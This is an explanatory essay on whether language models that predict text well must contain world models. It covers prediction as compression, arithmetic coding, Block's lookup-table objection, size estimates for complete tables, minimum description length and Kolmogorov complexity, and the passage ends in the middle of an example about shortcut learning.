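# Lookup tables, compression and world models in language models

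## Prediction, compression and the question of what a model has learned

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training a model to predict text is mathematically the same task as training it to compress text, which means storing it in fewer bits. Some researchers conclude from this that a language model that predicts well enough must contain a compressed model of the world the text came from. Critics object that a very large table of stored answers could make the same predictions without modeling anything.

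### Tokens, parameters and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic that stay the same whatever text comes in are the network's parameters, and there are often billions of them. The network also computes numbers along the way, called activations, which change with every input. The chain ends with a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. To write text, the program picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

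Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions worthless. As Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026), training means running the network over real text, checking how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and slightly adjusting the parameters to raise that probability. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of facts. If the network learns either, it does so because they help it predict the next token.

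### Why a predictor is a compressor

Compression uses few bits for likely outcomes and many for unlikely ones. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that the ideal code length for an outcome of probability p is −log2 p bits. An outcome of probability 1/2 therefore takes one bit, one of probability 1/4 takes two, and one of probability 1/1,024 takes ten. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) traces prediction and compression to the same source. A pattern that permits prediction also makes some outcomes likelier than others, and likely outcomes can have short descriptions.

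The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the code lengths add up. In an invented example, a bad predictor and a good predictor each predict the sentence "The kettle is boiling", in which each word is one token. The bad predictor always gives equal probability to each of the 65,536 tokens in its vocabulary, while the good predictor has learned some English.

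| Token | Good predictor | Bits | Bad predictor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 | 1/65,536 | 16 |
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/65,536 | 16 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 | 1/65,536 | 16 |
| boiling | 1/2 | 1 | 1/65,536 | 16 |
| Whole sentence | 1/131,072 | 17 | 1/2^64 | 64 |

A predictor can also do worse than uniform guessing. If the good predictor had given "boiling" a one-in-a-million chance, that word alone would have taken about 20 bits to encode.

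It is not obvious how to reach these ideal lengths, since many tokens should take only a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The coder divides the line from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that occurred, divides that slice in the same way using the predictions for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. After "The kettle is boiling", the good predictor leaves a slice 1/131,072 wide, which a binary fraction of 18 digits can identify. The bad predictor's slice needs 65 digits. In general, the code's length is the ideal length, rounded up, plus one bit, so the overhead is at most two bits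 however long the text is.

To decode the text, the receiver runs the same model, divides the line again and finds the slice that contains the number. That slice gives the first token, and the receiver repeats the step inside it to get the next. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), a study of such compressors in practice, points out that this recovers the text only if both ends have identical models and settings. The 18 bits are therefore enough only for a receiver that already has the model.

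The average code length per token is the loss: 4.25 bits for the good predictor on this sentence and 16 for the bad one. It also goes by the names cross-entropy and log-perplexity, and it is the very quantity that training pushes down. Language models have thus had a compression objective all along, as Delétang and colleagues observe, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the process simply as "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)". Loss has a floor, because nobody can be certain what a stranger will write next. If D is the true distribution of texts and M the model's, the average code length of a text is

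H(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M).

The first term on the right, the entropy, is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no predictor can remove. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because of the model's errors.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is less straightforward. The obvious method is to treat a short code as a high probability. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that efficient prediction and efficient compression match to within two bits per text if the compressor preserves order, meaning that texts in dictionary order have codes in the same order, as they do in arithmetic coding. For other compressors the match can fail badly if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most cryptographers believe. For example, a file might consist of a long scrambled string followed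 by the short key that generated it. A compressor that processes the whole file at once can store only the key, but a predictor working from left to right reaches the string before the key and can only guess at it. A good compressor therefore need not give a good predictor, but the argument about world models requires only that a good predictor give a good compressor, which it always does.

### Storing answers and working them out

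Arithmetic coding is lossless, which means it reproduces the original exactly, as a ZIP file does. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, permanently discards detail. A language model combined with an arithmetic coder compresses a given text losslessly, but the model's parameters alone are a lossy compression of the training text. Most passages cannot be recovered from them, though some can. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a paper on copyright, describes the recoverable cases as compression that preserves certain training data with high fidelity.

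These are cases of memorisation, in which a model stores particular training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Generalisation is correct prediction on cases that were not in the training data. To tell the two apart, researchers test the model on held-out text, which they have kept out of training. For instance, OpenAI has compared 13 of its models on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Memorisation cannot easily explain a low loss on held-out text, provided that neither the text nor anything very similar was in the training data.

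In an artificial language, the line between generalization and memorization can be exact. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses one with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, where a string of six tokens takes 35.44 bits to encode under uniform guessing. A predictor that knew the rules that generate the strings, but had no record of which strings appeared in training, would need 20.93 bits. If a trained network encodes a string from its training data in fewer bits than that, the extra saving can only come from information stored about that string. No one can draw the same line for English, because no one has the full rules that generate it.

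The extreme case of storage is the lookup table, which pairs each input with its output so that a program can find the answer instead of computing it. *What's the smallest possible LLM?* (Sloan, 2025) illustrates this with two programs that square the whole numbers from 1 to 10. One multiplies the number by itself, and the other looks up the answer in the list 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49, 64, 81, 100. Nobody could tell the programs apart by their answers to these inputs, but given 11, the first returns 121 and the second has no entry. To cover the numbers up to a million, the list would need a million entries, while the multiplication would need no change. A table is still the sensible choice on a machine with fast memory and a slow processor, and Sloan notes that many video-game programmers chose tables over arithmetic.

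According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a model's effective description grows in size with the amount of data when the model memorises, but only with the complexity of the regularity when it exploits one. The paper also allows that one system may combine pockets of memorisation with real understanding.

### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

An almanac and an orrery (a clockwork model of the solar system) can both give the position of Mars on a certain date. The almanac lists the position under that date, while the orrery has a part for each planet, arranged as the planets are, and turning the handle moves the parts to where the planets will be. A world model in a language model would resemble the orrery. It would be an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the text, and the network would use it to compute its output. *Reasoning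 as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things and processes, meaning that their parts are related to one another as the parts of the real thing are, and that they affect what the model does. Experimenters need a stricter definition, but this one is enough to state the dispute.

The best-known defender of the view that prediction leads to world models is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In a talk with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described text as a projection of the world and said that a network trained to predict internet text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, saying that to predict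 the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

Sutskever argues, roughly, that a network that compresses text very well must have found the regularities in it. In his view, those regularities come from the people who write the text and the things they write about, so a network that captures them all must also capture what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things. As early evidence he cites a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Once it predicted well enough, one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, though the network was never trained to do this. The network did discover something behind the text, but a single number for a reviewer's mood is much less than a model of the world.

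Sutskever's other illustration is a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. The name is the next token, and predicting it seems to require having followed the plot. Some arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on the word "well". With ten equally likely suspects, encoding the name takes about 3.3 bits. A predictor that has solved the mystery and gives the right name a 90 per cent probability needs 0.15 bits. Solving the mystery therefore saves some three bits in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens, a tiny change in the loss compared with what spelling and grammar contribute. If deep understanding develops, it comes with the last small improvement in prediction. The example also has a weakness, because a network whose training data included the novel, or a review that gave away the ending, could name the murderer without following any of the clues.

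*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) claims only that models trained on prediction may implicitly acquire knowledge of how their environment works. Sutskever makes the stronger claim that very good prediction requires such knowledge, and a lookup table is a potential counterexample only to this stronger claim.

Queloz and Beckmann argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) that compression alone does not guarantee much insight. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, without learning anything about the heavens. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding brings compression with it but is not the same thing. Sutskever could answer that shorthand soon reaches its limit, and that compressing the records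 much further takes something like Kepler's laws. The question then is how much the records are compressed, and what counts towards their compressed size.

Other critics reject the idea in principle. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and two co-authors, 2021) argues that a language model's training data is only form, strings of symbols, and gives no access to meaning. Bender (2024) defines meaning as the relation between linguistic form and something external to language. On this view, the model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and the model is a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine. The 2021 paper also cites evidence that models' apparent understanding disappeared when researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding. Those models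 date from around 2019, so the finding is weak evidence about today's. The argument from form does not depend on which models were tested. It establishes that the network has never encountered a kettle, but leaves open whether the patterns in text about kettles carry enough information to rebuild some of the facts about them. Experiments can address that question.

Skeptics have different objections. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that world models are essential to intelligence and that language models lack the grounding and planning it requires, so he wants different architectures. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which reports his position, argues nearly the opposite, that even a rich world model would be "a representation without a practice" and would bring a machine no closer to meaning. Someone who accepts this could still agree that the representation exists. By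 contrast, the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many flat denials rest on misconceptions, and endorses the reply that a simple training objective can produce complicated subsidiary objectives.

Performance alone has not settled whether language models have world models. They do many things that psychologists once thought required one, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports that their causal reasoning often lacks the abstraction a world model should provide. It also finds some similar lapses in people. Could a lookup table predict text as well as a system that models the world? If so, how would anyone know which of the two a trained network contains?

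## The lookup-table objection and how large a complete table would be

The lookup-table objection began as a criticism of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and with a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that could pass without thinking because it had "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli" (quoted in Shieber 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*). They wrote that such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition but would not fit the ordinary idea of thinking. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, they wanted a definition that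 took account of how a machine arrives at its responses.

### How Block's machine answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block worked out the lookup-table objection in full. He was arguing against the view that conversational intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

If the test lasts an hour, people can type only a limited amount, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who write down every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They record the list on tape and add a simple program to search it.

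The judge types a first sentence. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, again picks one at random and types its fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up, without ever working out what to say.

Block also describes a more compact version, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point in the conversation. This avoids storing the same openings repeatedly. McDermott adds that the table would also have to store the timing of each reply. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would soon notice if a machine did both at the same speed.

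Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Yet the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so intelligence cannot simply be the capacity to do that. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. In his view, Martians could have a psychology very different from ours and still be intelligent, provided that they were not searching a tape.

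One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are playing each other. His moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess. Anyone who learned of the trick would withdraw their praise without changing what they meant by it.

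McDermott is less sure that the table is stupid. If a program could simulate a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table to make it run faster. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to the converted one.

The table's origin matters less to the narrower question of world models. An astronomer may have used an orrery to compile an almanac, but the almanac still has no parts that stand for planets. Suppose one judge types "I filled the kettle and switched it on" and another types "The kettle is full and it's on". Both describe the same situation, but Block's tree puts them on separate branches and stores everything that might follow twice. Like the almanac, the tree has no part that stands for what is being described, in this case the kettle being on. A system with a world model could reach the same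 internal state from both sentences and continue from there.

### Counting the entries

Block knew his table was absurdly large. He cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's test might use 100 such sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 possible conversations, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

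Conversations are hard to count because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. The computer scientist Hector Levesque avoids this problem in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) by using addition. His Summation Room is a variation on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. In Levesque's version, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the sums.

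One possible rulebook, Book A, is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels. At the last level, the person finds the sum and copies it out. The book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, Levesque's figure, which is far above the usual estimate, each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries.

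Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it. The person starts with the rightmost column, adds its twenty digits one at a time with the table, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest to the next column. Each digit takes three lookups, so a column takes 60 and the whole sum takes 600. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

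Levesque also considers a book that has a much larger table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. This table has 10^20 entries, which he thought was about the most anyone could build at the time. The person uses it to add up the list one number at a time. Levesque counts this as addition too, in base ten billion instead of base ten. A procedure can therefore combine storage with calculation, and the size of the stored part does not determine what kind of procedure it is. He looks instead at whether the method extends easily to other cases. Book B might need one more page to handle lists of any length, whereas Book A would grow ten-billion-fold with every number added to the list.

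The number of entries in a complete table for a language model is easy to calculate because the model's vocabulary and context window, the longest input it can take, are both known. Sloan considers a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and a context window of 200,000 tokens, which are roughly the figures for Claude 3.7, a model Anthropic released in 2025. A complete table would need 65,000^200,000 entries, or about 10^962,583. Written out in full, that number would fill a book of about 300 pages.

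Sloan allows 16 bits for each entry, which is enough to name one token. A table that stored a full list of probabilities, as a language model produces, would need tens of thousands of times more space, but this raises the exponent by only about five. The length of the context matters far more:

| Context in tokens | Entries | Storage at 16 bits per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,000 | 130 kilobytes |
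| 2 | 4.2 billion | 8.5 gigabytes |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 550 terabytes |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 36 million terabytes |
| 17 | 6.6 × 10^81 | 1.3 × 10^82 bytes |
| 200,000 | about 10^962,583 | about 10^962,583 bytes |

A complete lookup table for two tokens would fit on a phone, but one for 17 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

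Most of these inputs are gibberish that no user would type, but excluding them still leaves an enormous number. Shieber uses a figure of about five bits per word for English, based on work by Shannon. At that rate, there are about 2^750,000 plausible texts of 200,000 tokens (some 150,000 words), which is more than 10^225,000.

### What the size of the table rules out

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, focuses on how fast the table grows. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow like a power of the problem's length n, such as n^2, and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^n. For n = 200, n^2 is 40,000 and 2^n is about 10^60. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each additional token multiplies the number of entries by the vocabulary size.

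Aaronson is mainly arguing against the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that no computer can simulate the understanding of a human mathematician. Since the table is finite, a computer could in principle reproduce anyone's side of a conversation of limited length. Penrose would therefore have to claim instead that any program that can do this must be about as inefficient as the table. In 2011, Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim and little hope of a proof either way. The claim is now hard to believe, because programs that fit on a few disks can hold long conversations.

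Aaronson also reports a reply that critics have made to Searle. They agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but point out that no such table could exist. To explain how a program with the same behaviour could be compact and efficient, they say, one would have to suppose that it had representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. This is close to Sutskever's argument about compression. Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

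Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out a lookup table. He estimates that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe. A table covering every conversation of n bits needs about 2^n entries, so a memory of 10^200 bits runs out when conversations reach around 670 bits. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

A later calculation gives even shorter times. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, starts with a memory the size of the universe that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across. It could keep up a conversation for 37 seconds. The limit drops to 27 seconds if the machine also has to fetch its answers in time, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A memory with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic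 centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds. More storage hardly helps, because each additional second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the universe were ten times as old and its radius ten times as large, the 37-second limit would increase by only 0.6 seconds.

A judge cannot try every conversation, so Shieber treats the test as a statistical proof. If a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it will succeed in more than three quarters of 1,000 chosen at random is at most about one in 10^27. This bound depends on choosing at random from all possible conversations. Real users ask many of the same things, so a table of common exchanges would do much better in their conversations.

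Block had anticipated the point about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and he thought such a claim must hold in every logically possible case, whether or not physics allows it. He also considered an amended definition, on which intelligence means replying sensibly without the required resources growing exponentially. He replied that this concedes his point, because the new definition refers to what goes on inside the machine.

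Shieber accepts that the table is logically possible, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Block has shown that sensible replies do not logically guarantee any particular kind of processing. The calculations show that nobody could build a complete table except for very short inputs. Block's table refutes Sutskever if he means that very good prediction logically entails a world model. It is not a counterexample if he means that any predictor people could actually build would have one, though that does not prove him right.

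Another of Block's imaginary machines shows how a system could have a world model without being intelligent. It works out a person's replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in that person's body. Its size need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block suspects that this machine would not be intelligent either, although it would contain an extremely detailed model of one part of the world.

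### Tables with gaps

A trained network cannot be a complete lookup table, but it could be one with gaps. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a view on which training stores a huge number of input-output pairs in the parameters, and the network answers by retrieving them. Yetman contrasts this with using representations, which are internal states that carry information about some feature and help cause the system's behaviour, enabling it to deal with that feature reliably even when circumstances change a little.

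A simple lookup table with gaps is easy to expose. Levesque notes that a book containing 10^20 of the 10^200 possible sums would fail on almost every list of numbers chosen at random.

Yetman describes an experiment on colours by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) that tests for this kind of failure. They gave a language model 60 colour names paired with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. These colours all came from a limited part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from a different part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the colour space, which gave the codes new names but kept the relations between the colours the same. The model was unlikely to have seen these pairs in training, yet it scored 36 per cent. When they paired codes and names at random, it scored 13 per cent. Memorised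 pairs do not explain these results. A success rate of about a third does not suggest an excellent map of colour, although Yetman points out that the strict marking counted "wine" as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

A more flexible table could handle some new inputs by answering from the most similar stored cases, which is known as approximate retrieval. Yetman gives the example of a translator that compares words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has entries for "cat" (*chat*) and "kitten" (*chaton*), but none for "kitty". Since "kitty" shares the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", the translator answers *chaton*, which is reasonable. But "kitchen" shares *ki*, *it* and *en* with "kitten", so the translator wrongly answers *chaton* for that too.

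Arithmetic gives a similar result. Sloan's table of the squares of 1 to 10 has no entry for 5.5, but averaging the entries for 5 and 6 gives 30.5, close to the correct 30.25. Beyond the end of the table, repeatedly adding 19, the difference between the last two entries, gives 119 instead of 121 for the square of 11, and 290 instead of 400 for the square of 20. The estimates are good near the stored cases and get worse further away.

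Yetman replies that approximate retrieval itself requires representation, because the translator has to represent features of words to compare them. That is true, but the features in this case are pairs of letters. Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether language models represent only text or also the world beyond it. A network might represent a great deal about spelling and grammar, and answer a question about a kettle from the most similar sentences it had stored, without any internal state that tracked whether the kettle was on.

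This partial-table objection is weaker than Block's, because the table no longer has to give a sensible answer to every possible input. It is also harder to dismiss by counting entries, since a partial table can be as small as its designer likes. Block thought that a machine that had to do only as well as most people in a long test might manage with a few stored trees and "a bag of tricks", because people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

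He took the tricks from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program, about 200 lines long, picked out keywords and answered with stock phrases. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

Language models can now do far more than chat, so a partial table that explained their abilities would need an enormous number of entries and a very good measure of similarity. The better the measure, the less the system would resemble a table. A system that treated two sentences as alike whenever they described the same situation, however different the wording, would already have much of what a world model is supposed to provide.

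A size limit would also make it harder for a partial table to succeed by storing more cases. McDermott mentions that David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed such a limit for the Turing test in the late 1990s. They wanted a program to hold a sensible conversation and also be small enough that it had to compress information about the world.

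## Why a compressor must be charged for its own size

Anyone can compress a file to a single bit if the decompressor's size isn't counted, because the decompressor can contain a copy of the file and print it on receiving the bit. Mahoney (2003) published a working program of this kind as a joke in *Better Archiver with Recursive Functionality (BARF)*. It reduces each of the 14 files in a well-known benchmark to one byte, the file's number, because the program, which is about a megabyte long, already contains the files. For any other file that it cannot shorten, BARF removes the first byte and hides it in the file's name.

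A compressor's score should count everything the receiver needs to recover the text. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which explains the rules of a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, gives the extreme case of a one-gigabyte decompressor that prints the whole text from an empty archive. To prevent this, the contest adds the decompressor's size to the archive's size, so moving the text into the decompressor doesn't improve the score.

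### The two-part code

Statisticians apply the same rule to models. A two-part code describes the model first and then the data as encoded with the model's help. If H is the model (or hypothesis) and D is the data, the length of the code is L(H) + L(D|H). The term L(D|H) is the familiar code length of the data under the model. A model compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D),

where L(D) is the length of the data written out plainly.

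A decompressor that cheats by storing the whole file has an L(D|H) of zero, but its L(H) is at least as large as L(D). At the opposite extreme, a model that gives every possible file the same probability takes only a few bits to describe, but leaves L(D|H) as long as the original. Useful models lie between these extremes. Each bit of the model must also count as much as a bit of the archive. The Hutter Prize page points out that if model bits counted only half as much, the best strategy would again be to store the whole file in the model.

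The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, says to choose the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to describe the data D with its help. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but may miss most of the points by a long way, and the code must then record those errors. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through every point, but it needs as many coefficients as there are points and usually predicts new points badly. The shortest total description tends to come from a fairly simple curve that leaves small errors.

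### A million sums

Suppose the data are a million lines, each with two random ten-digit numbers and their sum. Each ten-digit number takes 33.2 bits if it may begin with zeros, and the sum takes 34.2 bits if it is encoded independently of the two numbers. The plain file is therefore about 100.7 million bits, or 12.6 megabytes. A program that adds the numbers might take 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code.

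| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the data, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 100.7 million | 100.7 million |
| Addition program | 1,000 | 66.4 million | 66.4 million |
| Table of these million lines | 100.7 million | 0 | 100.7 million |
| Complete table of sums | 3.4 × 10^21 | 66.4 million | 3.4 × 10^21 |

The addition program saves a third of the file. It cannot save more, because the numbers to be added are random and the sender still has to transmit them. The table of the training data saves nothing because it is a copy of that data. Levesque's complete table has 10^20 entries. Even if it lists only the sums, in order, it is 34 trillion times as long as the training data.

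The contrast is sharper if the receiver already has the numbers and needs only the sums. A list of the sums takes 34.2 million bits, while the addition program that replaces it takes 1,000. The program is shorter than the list only if there are at least 30 sums.

The complete table would be 3.4 × 10^21 bits long, but a program not much longer than the addition program could print it by adding every pair of numbers in turn. An object can therefore be much longer than its shortest description.

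### The shortest possible description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. The definition in *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) includes the length of any input the program reads, so moving data out of the program and into a separate file doesn't reduce the total.

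Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a single line of code can print it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

Most files, like the coin tosses, can barely be compressed, if at all. There are 2^n files of n bits but far fewer short descriptions for them, so fewer than one file in 250 can be shortened by even one byte. Text can be compressed because it is a very unusual kind of file.

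No program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every input. Running all the shorter programs to see which print the data doesn't work, because some would run forever and there is no general way to tell these from programs that are merely slow. Each shorter description that researchers find lowers the upper bound on the complexity, but they can almost never prove that nothing shorter exists. For example, the first thousand digits of π look random, and someone who did not recognise them would find no way to compress them, yet a short program prints them all.

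In practice, users of minimum description length choose a limited family of descriptions, such as polynomials, in which they can calculate the shortest one. As Grünwald notes, they will then miss any regularity that the family cannot express.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data are. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as an example. A programmer can write a Python interpreter in Lisp once and place it in front of any Python program, so the shortest Lisp program is longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter.

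The choice of language can allow the same cheat. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to design a language in which a very short program prints one particular long string. This does not violate the theorem, because an interpreter for the rigged language must contain a description of the string. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected the values from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and he thought this would make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically a definite number. For very short data, the constant can matter a great deal. With 30 sums, the choice of language could decide whether the addition program is shorter than the list, but with a million sums a few hundred bits make no difference.

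### Ruling out a table by its length

A limit on length can also be used to test for lookup tables. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) describes a hypothetical black box that takes in strings, returns strings, and seems to compute some function f. No finite number of correct answers can prove that the box isn't looking them up. But a table has to grow with every input-output pair it covers, while a program that computes f does not. So if the tester knows the length of the program inside, and the box gives more correct answers than a table of that length could hold, the program is not a lookup table.

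To put a number on this, Harwood works out the size of the smallest possible table. A program counts as a table if it stores some representation of every input–output pair and searches the list for the one it needs. The entries may be in code, with short codewords for strings that appear often. Let the table have m entries, with inputs and outputs counted separately, and let the i-th distinct string appear n_i times. The best length for its codeword is log2(m/n_i) bits, which is Shannon's ideal length with n_i/m as the probability. The smallest table therefore takes

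L_min = Σ n_i log2(m/n_i) = m H(P) bits,

where H(P) is the entropy of the entries, or the average number of bits each one needs. A real table would be longer, because it would also need code to search the list and translate the codewords.

Harwood's example is a box with a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the entries are different, a table of m entries needs m log2 m bits, which reaches a million when m is about 63,000. Half of those entries are inputs and half are outputs, so a box that handles more than about 31,500 inputs correctly cannot be using a table. Harwood advises testers to choose inputs with varied outputs, because repeated outputs take up less room.

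The argument assumes that the tester knows the program's true length and that the table uses bits to store its inputs. Sloan's list of squares doesn't store them, because the position of each answer shows which number it belongs to. A table like that could fit about 63,000 outputs into a million bits, so the tester would need twice as many correct answers to rule it out. A box that passes the test might also compute a different function that matches f on the inputs tried.

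Readers of the post raised objections, and some of them narrow its conclusion considerably. One reader made a point like Levesque's, that a program can combine calculation with storage. It might find the remainder when x is divided by some number, and then look up the answer for that remainder. Harwood agreed, but said such a program has already captured something about the function. For instance, a program can square the last digit of a whole number of any size by isolating the digit and looking it up in a list of ten squares. A tester who wanted to exclude tables from every part of a program could count only the distinct outputs, and this function has ten.

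Another reader argued that computing a function is a very good way of compressing its table. For example, the best way to compress the complete table of sums is to write an addition program. Harwood accepted that two programs that agree on every possible input hardly differ in any interesting way. But a table with fewer entries than there are possible inputs must fail on some of them. Two AI systems could do equally well in training, one by working out the best action and the other by looking it up, and then behave very differently in a new environment. Knowing which method each system uses would help to predict its behavior.

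The same reader thought that it rarely matters whether a program is a table, and that the important question is which algorithm it uses. This is the most serious objection for language models. If a network predicts more text correctly than it could have stored, it is not purely a table, but it could be using anything from spelling rules to a model of the world.

### Shortcuts also compress

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn regards compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. He starts from Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full listing and also gives reliable predictions. Memorisation is the limiting case in which a model achieves no compression. A model that does compress its data may do so with a shortcut, such as classifying images by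 a texture or background that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data.

Suppose there are 100,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with 95 per cent of the cows on grass and 95 per cent of the camels on sand. Without a model, each label takes one bit, for a total of 100,000 bits. The rule "grass means cow" takes very few bits to state and reduces the labels to about 28,600 bits. It compresses the data very well, but it would be useless in a zoo, where the ground doesn't reliably indicate the animal.

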